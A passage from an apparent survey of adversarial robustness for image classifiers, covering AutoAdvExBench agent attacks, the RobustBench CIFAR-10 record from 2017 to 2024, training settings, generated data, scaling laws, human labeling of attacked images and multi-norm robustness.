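| All agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 research defenses to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. In the first study, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. But the agent also never found the right fix when a defense's obfuscated gradients pointed in useless directions, and finding that fix is what distinguishes an adaptive attack from a standard one. A successful attack also doesn't show whether the defense works in its best form,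 because the benchmark sometimes uses simplified versions.

The scores are for models from the first half of 2025, and much stronger agents have appeared since, so 37% is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Even then, the first study's agent took only 24 to 56 hours on one graphics processor for all 75 defenses, less than an hour each, and cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. A leaderboard could afford to run such an agent on every submission and put any lower accuracy it found in the best known column. It could not easily rank by the agent's result alone, because different networks would face different attacks, and a network tested before a better agent came out would keep its higher score until someone retested it.

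## Where the gains in robust accuracy came from

Even an accurate score doesn't show why one network beats another. The higher-ranked network may rank higher because of a better training method, or because of better settings, a different architecture, extra images or more compute. RobustBench ranks networks without separating these causes, and most record-setting papers changed several of them at once.

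### The record from 2017 to 2024

The table tracks the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255, omitting a few smaller gains. Scores for pre-2020 networks come from later AutoAttack runs.

| Year | Main change | Architecture | Extra images | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 44.04% | |
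| 2019 | TRADES, a new loss | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 53.08% | 9.04 |
| 2019 | Unlabeled images | WideResNet-28-10 | Collected | 59.53% | 6.45 |
| 2020 | Larger network, new settings | WideResNet-70-16 | Collected | 65.87% | 6.34 |
| 2021 | Data augmentation | WideResNet-70-16 | Collected | 66.56% | 0.69 |
| 2023 | Better image generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% | 4.13 |
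| 2023 | Revised architecture | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 71.07% | 0.38 |
| 2024 | New balance of network and data, more compute | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% | 2.64 |

Over these seven years, the best network's error rate under attack fell from about 56% to 26%. MeanSparse, which scored 75.28% under AutoAttack in 2024, has no row because a stronger attack reduced its accuracy below that of the network it modifies.

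The gain in each row reflects everything that changed in that step, whether or not the paper emphasized it. Comparing only WideResNet-34-10 networks trained without extra images gives a cleaner breakdown. Pang, Yang and colleagues (*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, 2020) trained such a network with the Mądry group's method but more careful settings, and it reached 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best such network on RobustBench, from a 2022 paper, reaches 58.04%.

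| Source of the gain | From | To | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better settings for the 2017 method | 44.04% | 52.19% | 8.15 |
| Newer training methods | 52.19% | 58.04% | 5.85 |
| Extra images, larger networks and more compute | 58.04% | 73.71% | 15.67 |

The numbers would shift somewhat if the comparisons were made in a different order. Extra images might have helped the 2017 network more or less than they help a modern one, and the networks in the last row also use some of the newer methods. Still, about half of the total gain came with more data, larger networks and more compute, and settings contributed more than new methods did.

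### Early stopping and other settings

The largest single step in the record came with TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. It changes the loss that adversarial training minimizes:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for image x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists agree and grows as they differ more. The first term penalizes wrong answers on unaltered images. The second term penalizes the network for changing its answer when the attacker changes the image. β sets the balance between the two terms.

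Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the altered one. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β at 5, the second term is 1.13, about ten times the first, so training mostly pushes the two predictions to agree.

TRADES used a new loss and scored 9 points higher than the Mądry group's network on the same architecture, but it also had a shorter training run. The TRADES code stopped after 76 epochs (passes through the training images), one epoch after it lowered the learning rate, whereas the Mądry group trained for 200.

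Stopping early helps because of robust overfitting. An adversarially trained network often reaches its best robust accuracy on test images soon after the learning rate drops. If training continues, the network gets better at withstanding attacks on the training images but worse on new ones. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice and colleagues studied this effect and recommended setting some training images aside and keeping the version of the network with the highest PGD accuracy on them. Their network, trained with the plain 2017 method and early stopping, has a robust accuracy of 53.42% on RobustBench, slightly higher than the TRADES network, which is half as wide.

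According to Pang and colleagues, the first leaderboards showed that early stopping alone could match the gains from almost all the improvements proposed by then, including TRADES. But TRADES had also stopped early, so early stopping could not explain why plain adversarial training had caught up with it. Pang and colleagues compared the code and found that Rice's group used a different weight decay, drew the attack's random starting points differently and ran the normalization layers in another mode during the attack. In their experiments, switching between the two sets of settings changed robust accuracy by about 5 points.

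Weight decay pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each update. A slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, about the distance between the 61st and 77th networks on RobustBench. Of the 21 training methods whose settings Pang and colleagues tabulated, four used 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 shrinks each weight by 0.005% per update and one of 0.0002 shrinks it by 0.002%, a difference few readers of a paper would notice.

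Other routine choices also had large effects. ResNet-18, a small network, reached 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained using ordinary gradient descent with momentum, but only 42.39% with the AdamW optimizer. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 images lowered a WideResNet-34-10's accuracy under PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%, but raising the learning rate in proportion recovered most of the lost accuracy. Increasing the learning rate gradually at the start of training made almost no difference.

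Without AutoAttack, stopping each attack during training soon after it fools the network would have looked like an improvement. It raises clean accuracy by about 4 points and hardly changes accuracy under PGD, but in one version of the test it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 46.04%.

These results cast doubt on many comparisons in the literature. A researcher who trains a new method with a weight decay of 0.0005 and compares it with a published network that used 0.0002 may credit the method with a gain that came from the weight decay. A mismatch in settings can also make a good method look useless. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with better settings and got a result that was then state of the art. Their experiments used only CIFAR-10, and they warned that the best settings might differ on other datasets.

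### Collected and generated images

Carmon and colleagues set their 2019 record by adding unlabeled images to the training data. They used an ordinary classifier to guess the missing labels, then trained a network adversarially on these images and CIFAR-10 together. The network was smaller than the one TRADES used, but its robust accuracy was 6.45 points higher.

Gowal and colleagues ran a better test in 2020, training a WideResNet-70-16 both with and without extra collected images. Its robust accuracy was 65.87% with them and 57.14% without, a difference of 8.73 points. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) listed the top five networks trained with extra images and the top five trained without them. Even the fifth-best network with extra images, at 59.64%, was ahead of the best one without.

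Researchers then turned to generated images. A generative model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can produce millions of new ones. Training a classifier on these images improves its robust accuracy, probably because it overfits less when it trains on new variations instead of the same images hundreds of times.

In March 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues published networks trained with 1 million generated images, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* used 100 million later that year. RobustBench lists the same three architectures from both papers:

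| Architecture | 1 million generated images | 100 million generated images |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 56.66% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 66.10% |

Training on a hundred times as many images raised robust accuracy by 1.8 to 2.7 points, although differences between the two papers' training settings may account for some of the gain. The largest network in the last column came within half a point of the 66.56% that Rebuffi and colleagues reached with collected images.

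The quality of the images matters as well as their number. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) tested this by sorting 6 million generated images into ten groups of 600,000, based on how easily a separate network could tell them from real images. The researchers then trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the CIFAR-10 training set. Robust accuracy differed by up to 4 points between the most and least realistic groups.

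This helps explain the jump in 2023. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* used a newer generator, and its WideResNet-28-10 reached 67.31% robust accuracy with 20 million generated images. The same architecture had reached 63.38% with 100 million images from the older generator. Some of the 3.93-point difference may come from other changes in training, but the number of images cannot explain it, since the better network was trained on a fifth as many.

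*FastAT Benchmark* warns that training on hundreds of millions of generated images may blur the line between training and test images and make robustness look better than it is. A generator that has seen only the training set cannot copy test images directly, but it could produce close matches where the two sets are similar. The paper cites earlier work by some of the same researchers as evidence but does not measure the effect itself. Testing the leading networks on newly collected photographs of the same ten classes would be a good way to measure it.

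### Network size and architecture

Larger networks also raised robust accuracy. In the table of generated images, a WideResNet-70-16 scored 3.47 points higher than a WideResNet-28-10 with 1 million generated images and 2.72 points higher with 100 million. The larger network has about 267 million parameters (adjustable weights), seven times as many as the smaller one. With collected images, the difference in the 2020 paper was 3.11 points. Size seems to matter less without extra data. LAS-AT, a 2022 method that used none, gained only 1.35 points from replacing a WideResNet-34-10 with a WideResNet-70-16.

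Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found the same pattern in a more systematic way. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using more than 10,000 hours of GPU time, and varied:

- the size of the network and its activation function;
- the loss (plain adversarial training or TRADES);
- the number of attack steps, from 1 to 10;
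- whether they trained for longer and averaged the weights over the course of training;
- whether they added 1 million generated images.

They then fitted a statistical model that predicted AutoAttack accuracy from these choices, and it predicted well for combinations it had not been fitted to. The most useful predictors were generated images, the loss and the number of parameters. The loss and weight averaging made a large difference without generated images, but they mattered less, and the number of parameters mattered more, when generated images were used.

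Changes to the architecture have brought little at the top of the leaderboard. Peng and colleagues redesigned the WideResNet in 2023 and gained 0.38 points over the previous record with the same number of generated images. A new loss function, a variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, brought a similar gain. A 2024 paper on it reported 67.73% for a WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million generated images, 0.42 points above the 2023 network with the same architecture and number of images. Both gains are larger than the usual gap between neighbors on the leaderboard, but neither comparison includes repeated training runs.

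Published results can be hard to reproduce even with the code at hand. Debenedetti and colleagues followed the recipe from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* for a WideResNet-70-16 with 1 million generated images. The paper had reported 63.58% robust accuracy, but they got 59.92%. They checked their code, architecture and settings and could not explain the difference. The 3.66-point shortfall is larger than three of the seven gains in the record table.

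### How much robustness compute can buy

Debenedetti and colleagues also related accuracy to the number of arithmetic operations in training. For the best network at each level of compute, accuracy grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.01. Ten times the compute would therefore raise a network's accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%. They concluded that adding compute alone was a poor way to improve robustness, and much less effective than in ordinary training.

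But their networks had at most 1 million generated images. Beyond a certain point, extra compute could only go into larger networks, stronger training attacks or more passes through the same data. Bartoldson and colleagues allowed the data to grow too. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted this formula to the loss on attacked test images:

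$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\eta}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images the network trains on. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how much the overall statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, and 0 is ideal. The generators in the study had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the training runs. This β is unrelated to the β in TRADES.

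The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third depends on neither, so it sets a floor that only better images can lower. Above that floor, enlarging only the network or only the dataset eventually stops helping, because the other term remains.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated most of the constants from 40 training runs with their best generator, then used three other generators to estimate the effect of image quality. The formula accurately predicted the loss for two more generators left out of the fit, which is a stricter test than fitting a curve to existing results.

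Training compute C, counted in arithmetic operations, is roughly 7,822 × N × D. For ordinary language model training, the factor is usually 6. It is much larger here because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in an image, and because adversarial training runs a ten-step attack before every update.

With a fixed budget, a larger network therefore means fewer images. To find the best split, replace D with C/(7,822 N) in the formula and look for the N with the lowest loss. At that point,

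$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}},\qquad N^{*}\propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D^{*}\propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

where B′ stands for B(1 + FID)^ζ. The first equation means that making the network 1% larger would lower the loss by as much as adding 1% more images. If one of the two helped more, moving compute toward it would improve the result.

For good images, the estimated exponents were 0.48 for network size and 0.52 for the amount of data. With 100 times the compute, the network should therefore be about 9 times as large and trained on about 11 times as many images. For images from the worst generator, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so the network should be 29 times as large and trained on only 3.5 times as many images, because poor images help less.

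By this measure, the 2023 record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its compute budget. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the same total compute to train a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million parameters. The smaller network could process about 3.4 times as many images during training. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network, and needs less than a third of the compute to classify an image.

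They raised the compute budget only after that. The record-holding WideResNet-94-16 processed 500 million images in training, including 300 million different generated ones, and used more than 10^21 operations. Its lead over the 2023 network is 3.02 points, of which 0.90 came from dividing the compute better and 2.12 from using more of it.

The study covers only WideResNets on CIFAR-10. Its formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, as the next section explains. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7% robust accuracy, more than the 2023 record.

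### MeanSparse

MeanSparse adds an operation meant to raise a trained network's robustness without retraining it. If a signal between two layers is close to its average, the operation replaces it with that average. It leaves larger deviations unchanged. The idea is that small variations carry little information about what is in the image, but an attacker can add up their many small effects.

MeanSparse's announced gains, measured with AutoAttack, were 1.57 points on the WideResNet-94-16, 1.01 on Peng's network, and 0.08 (four of 5,000 images) on a leading ImageNet network. But MeanSparse replaces a range of values with one average, which masks gradients as rounding does. The adaptive test that RobustBench reports therefore runs both of AutoAttack's versions of Auto-PGD with approximated gradients. Under that attack, the gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 disappeared, so there is still no good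 evidence that MeanSparse improved on the 2024 record.

### Training methods under matched conditions

*FastAT Benchmark* compares training methods without differences in architecture, settings or data. It reimplements more than 20 methods in one code base and trains each on a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule and batch size, and no extra images. Most of these methods replace the multi-step training attack with a single step to save time. The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10.

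| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack (mean ± standard deviation) | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training with weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 min |
| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 49 min |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 min |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 44 min |
| PGD adversarial training | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 116 min |
| ELLE | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 49 min |

The seven best methods finished between 49.44% and 50.49%. Weight averaging, a common technique that uses a running average of the weights as the final network, added 6.16 points to PGD adversarial training. That gain is about six times the spread among the seven methods. The single-step methods came close to the best result in less than half the time.

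ELLE's standard deviation across three runs is 25 points, which suggests that training collapsed in at least one of them. Single-step methods are prone to this kind of failure, in which a network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness. A leaderboard would not show this variation, because researchers submitting a network to RobustBench would naturally choose one from a run that worked. NuAT's rank also varied by dataset, from second on CIFAR-10 to last on CIFAR-100, where it scored 14.41%.

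Using equal settings does not guarantee that *FastAT Benchmark* compares methods fairly. Pang and colleagues, also using no extra images, measured 48.51% for plain PGD adversarial training on a ResNet-18, 4 points more than the benchmark did. *FastAT Benchmark* says it applied weight averaging to every method, but its results list PGD training both with and without it, so the plain version is a weak baseline. Some of the benchmark's makers also developed LIET and several other methods it tests. A test on one small network cannot show which methods would still help with 300 million generated images, where Debenedetti's results suggest that the choice of loss matters less.

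### Were the gains incremental?

Much of the evidence supports the view that the record consists of a method from 2017 plus better settings, more images and more compute. Every network in the record table was trained on adversarial examples generated as training proceeded. At the top of the leaderboard, a new architecture and a new loss each added about 0.4 points. Debenedetti and colleagues examined where the progress had come from and urged researchers to try more creative approaches.

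But the total gain was more than incremental. Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points, and the best network now makes fewer than half as many errors under attack. Even with the same architecture and no extra images, robust accuracy rose by 14 points. Progress was slow in the new training methods that most papers advertised.

A good reply to the critic is that learning how data and compute produce robustness is itself a scientific result. In 2018 it was not obvious that unlabeled images would add more than most new methods, or that a generator trained on the same 50,000 images could help nearly as much as extra collected images. The scaling laws later correctly predicted that a much smaller network would do at least as well for the same compute. The 0.9-point difference comes from one run of each network, but it is several times the standard deviation that *FastAT Benchmark* found for PGD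 training with weight averaging.

The reply is less convincing as a defense of ranking. The knowledge came from comparing pairs of networks that differed in one respect and from studies with hundreds of training runs, and the order of the table adds little to it. The two networks that isolate the effect of collected images rank 13th and 47th, and the ranking doesn't show that they are related. RobustBench made such studies easier by giving everyone the same test and publishing the networks. But it marks extra data only as present or absent, has no column for training compute, and gives its top rank to whoever combines the most improvements.

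This also affects who can compete. Debenedetti and colleagues report that training one large network for 400 epochs takes more than 16 days on four data-center GPUs, and the current record required far more data than they used. A run in *FastAT Benchmark* takes at most two hours on CIFAR-10, so a student with one GPU could test a new training method there. The resulting network, however, would rank around 70th on RobustBench.

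## The fixed budget and the highest score it allows

RobustBench scores networks on the assumption that an attacker who stays within the budget cannot change what an image shows. If a horse still looks like a horse after any change of up to 8/255 per pixel value, a network that answers "dog" is wrong. But if some allowed change makes people see a dog too, RobustBench still counts "dog" as an error.

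### Where 8/255 came from

Researchers chose budgets mostly by looking at altered pictures. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) limited its main experiments on ImageNet photographs to changes of at most 16 on the 0–255 scale, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. A year later, Mądry and colleagues used 8 for CIFAR-10. They wanted the allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, but they gave no reason for the figure and left better measures of similarity to future research. The one firm limit they mentioned is much higher, at half the full range, above which an attacker can turn any image uniformly gray.

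Some budgets then in use were probably too large. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) called 16/255 the norm on ImageNet, but showed an attack of that size erasing the curbs beside a bobsled and adding faint pictures to the white background. On CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues had reported in 2018 that changes of 25/255 could reliably fool human labelers. RobustBench's budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 are smaller, but that does not prove that the original label still fits every altered image.

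Visible noise in an image is no problem for the benchmark as long as people would still give the image the same label. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people to say whether photographs had been altered, and its instructions used 8/255 as the example of a highly perturbed image.

A single agreed budget made scores comparable. Accuracy under attack falls as the budget grows, so nobody can rank a network with 60% at 4/255 against one with 50% at 8/255. Training also fits a network to a particular budget. The MNIST network that Mądry's group trained at 0.3 held up well to that point, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. Testing such a network at 0.4 would mostly measure the mismatch between the two budgets. But if a shared budget is too large for some images, it affects every score in the table.

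### A predicted plateau

The scaling formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their training runs puts the floor of the loss at 0.48 if the generated images are perfect. They converted losses to accuracies with a straight line fitted to networks they had trained:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\times\text{loss},\qquad 1.2575-0.7496\times 0.48\approx 0.90$$

Perfect images don't exist. For one of the best generators in the study the floor is 0.56, and the same line gives about 84%.

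Progress toward the plateau would also be very slow. With perfect images and 10^25 operations, several thousand times the compute behind the current record, the formula predicts a loss of 0.53, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 86%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 data-center GPUs.

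The 90% figure is a rough estimate. The line fits the trained networks closely, but none of them had a robust accuracy much above 74%, so the rest is extrapolation. A second formula fitted to the same experiments has a floor of 0.52, which corresponds to 87%. The accuracies also come from a PGD attack that tends to give scores about a point higher than AutoAttack's. A plateau in the high 80s seems a fair reading, but only for WideResNets trained this way.

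Other estimates of the ceiling rest on different assumptions. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) treats a classifier's errors as a region of images, and an attacker succeeds on any image from which the budget can reach that region. The paper searches for the region that covers 8% of the images and grows least when expanded by the budget, which gives a ceiling of 90%. Real classifiers err more often on images that people also find hard to label, and requiring the same of the region lowers the ceiling to about 82%. The estimate applies only to classifiers with a clean error of at least 8%, so it doesn't cover the current leader, whose clean error is 6.3%. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) puts the unavoidable error for datasets such as CIFAR-10 at 25.0% to 32.7%, but this limits the accuracy that a proof can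 guarantee, and the calculation doesn't account for whether the guaranteed answers are correct.

### The images that fooled the best network

A plateau in a fitted curve could come from the training method or from the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their record-setting network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labeled the attacked versions, rated their confidence as high or low, and then labeled the clean versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, also labeled the attacked versions.

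The three people got an average of about 1,675 attacked images right, or 64%. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also correctly label all 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly:

$$\frac{7371+1675}{10000}=90.46\%$$

The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4, which got 1,160 right.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. About 39% of the invalid images were "deceptive", meaning the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. In some of these, the attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

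Removing the invalid images raises the network's score:

$$\frac{7371}{10000-727}=\frac{7371}{9273}=79.49\%$$

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing invalid images raises the network's accuracy only by shrinking the denominator, since the network classifies no additional images correctly. Human accuracy rises by about the same amount, so the gap between the network and people stays about the same.

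The attack also did not cause all the human errors. People scored about 25 points higher on the clean versions but still mislabeled roughly one in nine. The average person got 954 attacked images wrong, and would probably have mislabeled about 300 of them without the attack. A better estimate is therefore that invalid images made by the attack explain two thirds of the human shortfall of nearly 10%, though Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the whole shortfall to them.

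### How reliable is the human estimate?

Three raters from one research group are a very small sample. They knew CIFAR-10 well and knew the images had been attacked. The count of 727 also depends on the number of raters, because under the same rule, another rater could only change images from invalid to valid.

The assumption about the 7,371 other images matters less. The estimate would fall from 90.5% to 89.7% if people mislabeled 1% of them, and to 88.2% if they mislabeled 3%.

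A more serious limitation, which Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, is that the attack did not target humans directly. It searched for images that would fool the network, and some of them also fooled people. This resembles a transfer attack, which usually understates what a white-box attacker could do. Human robust accuracy at 8/255 could therefore be well below 90%, but no one can run a gradient-based white-box attack to check, because there is no known way to compute gradients through a person's visual system.

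Other studies suggest that small changes can mislead people, but they don't show how often this happens at 8/255. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that attacked images raised the error rate of people who saw them only briefly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues also reported that subtle changes influence human perception. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. This makes sense because random-looking noise no longer works on a robust network, so the attacker has to alter features that people also use.

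*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a lecture at which the audience saw two CIFAR-100 images altered within the 8/255 budget. Choosing from a short list of classes, most people mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the network had. This is anecdotal evidence from only two images, and Fort had developed the defense being attacked.

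A much larger study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. It collected 10,080 judgments from 60 people on 1,008 images. The researchers took pairs of robust ImageNet networks and searched an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently assigned to different classes. People then chose between those two classes. Each of the four networks used to make the images agreed with people about half the time. The design guarantees that average, since exactly one network in each pair can match a given person's choice. The informative result comes from 17 other RobustBench networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

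These images were newly created rather than altered from test images within a budget, so the study does not check the count of 727. But it does make it harder to argue that people would also make the remaining errors of robust networks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the images tended to vary in fewer directions as robust accuracy rose, but even the most robust networks assigned far more images to a class than people would.

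### Networks that ignore real changes

Ordinary adversarial examples exploit networks that are too sensitive to small changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied the opposite error. In an invariance-based adversarial example, a change within the budget alters the image's true label but not the network's prediction.

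One of their examples starts with a handwritten 3. Changing 20 pixels turns it into what people read as a 5. Suppose the budget allows 20 changed pixels, and compare two networks:

| Network | Answer for the original | Answer for the altered digit | Agrees with people? | Counted as robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | No | Yes, if no other allowed change fools it |
| B | 3 | 5 | Yes | No |

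Robust accuracy keeps the label 3 for every image within the budget, so network A gets credit for missing the change. A network that agrees with people about these images can't count as robust on this digit.

To measure the effect, Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 MNIST digits automatically, moving each toward a similar-looking digit of another class, and one of the researchers edited 50 more by hand. Forty people labeled the altered images. With an l-infinity budget of 0.4, at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

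The researchers then tested a network mathematically proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at that budget. On the 100 automatically made images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep original labels that people no longer accepted.

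If a person with an image editor can change the label of 88% of digits, a network that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of at most about 12%. The certified network scored over 70 points higher. A network can therefore outscore one that always agrees with people by ignoring changes that alter which digit people see.

A budget of 0.4 is nearly 13 times as large as 8/255, so the MNIST percentages are weak evidence about CIFAR-10. But the conflict arises for any image whose label can change within the budget, and the deceptive images suggest that CIFAR-10 has at least a few hundred of these. There may be more among the 7,371 images that the record network got right. Nobody checked whether an allowed change could turn some of those into another class while the network kept its answer.

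### The gap to 100%

The record network falls 26.29 points short of a perfect score. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute 7.27 of those points to invalid images and 19.02 to images that people can still label. Nearly three quarters of the gap is therefore a real failure under the benchmark's own threat model, and a realistic increase in compute alone is unlikely to close it.

The last several points are a bad target, because a network that labeled images as people do would be marked wrong on the 280 or so deceptive images and probably on many of the ambiguous ones. If a future network scored in the high 90s at 8/255, the first thing to check would be whether it no longer responded to real differences between classes. Even now, some of a network's narrow lead over networks with similar scores could come from keeping labels that no longer fit the images.

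Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark and designing attacks that cannot produce them. Removing the 727 invalid images is easy, but they came from attacks on one network, and attacks on another would make a somewhat different set invalid. Leaderboard maintainers would have to get people to check the attacked images for each new entry, or reuse a list that fits the 2024 record holder best.

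## Attacks and costs that the score leaves out

The leading CIFAR-10 network classifies 73.71% of test images correctly under AutoAttack when no pixel value may change by more than 8/255. The score leaves out attacks that exceed this limit by moving pixels sideways or changing a few of them by a large amount, often without making the image any harder for people to recognize. It also leaves out the accuracy the network loses on ordinary images.

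### Training against one norm and testing against another

The l1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all the values. With an l1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8, an attacker can move seven values through their whole range or all 3,072 values by about 0.65/255 each. An l-infinity budget of 4/255 rules out moving any value through its whole range, but it lets the attacker move all of them by 4/255, about six times as far as the l1 budget allows.

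Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to both kinds of change can be impossible. Their proof concerns a simple artificial task. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and d weak features that lean slightly toward it:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

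Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and α is 2, so η is 0.02. For a positive example, the weak features add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of their sum gives the right label about 98% of the time.

- An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.04, lowers every weak feature by that amount. The average sum falls from 200 to −200, while the strong feature only falls from 1 to 0.96.
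- An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 changes the strong feature from 1 to −1 and has nothing left to spend on the weak ones.

A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands the first attacker but fails against the second, and one that relies on the weak features does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier in this setting has an average error rate of at least 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than giving the same answer every time. They proved a nearly identical result for l-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts.

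Robustness to one type of attack carries over to others better on photographs, but not in every case. On CIFAR-10, a network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against l-infinity changes of 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could also use the l1 budget and pick whichever attack worked, and to 8.7% when the alternative was instead to rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. But a network trained only against l1 changes still had 53.4% accuracy under the l-infinity attack.

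They also trained networks against two attacks at once, using whichever one raised the loss more on each image. Accuracy under the worse of the two attacks was 61.1% for l-infinity and l1, and 65.7% for l-infinity and rotations. Both figures are about 5 points below what a network could reach if it resisted each attack as well as a network trained on that attack alone. This trade-off is much milder than the one in the proof. But training against individual attacks doesn't fully protect against mixtures of them. Combining a smaller rotation with a smaller l-infinity change lowered the 65.7% to 56.0%.

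Tramèr and Boneh's results on MNIST show that testing outside the trained norm can also give misleading results. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are 0, and the network trained against l-infinity changes of 0.3 learned to ignore values below about 0.3. An l1 or l2 attacker can push a few pixels past that threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD can't find those changes. The network looked robust to l1 and l2 changes until Tramèr and Boneh used attacks that need only its predictions.

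### Shifted and recolored images

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against one kind of attack at a time and tested each version against four kinds. The spatial attack moves pixels by small distances, and the recoloring attack changes the image's colors. The l-infinity budget is 8/255, the same as RobustBench's, but the l2 budget is 1, twice RobustBench's. The last column counts only images that the model classified correctly under all four attacks.

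| Trained against | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | Spatial | Recoloring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
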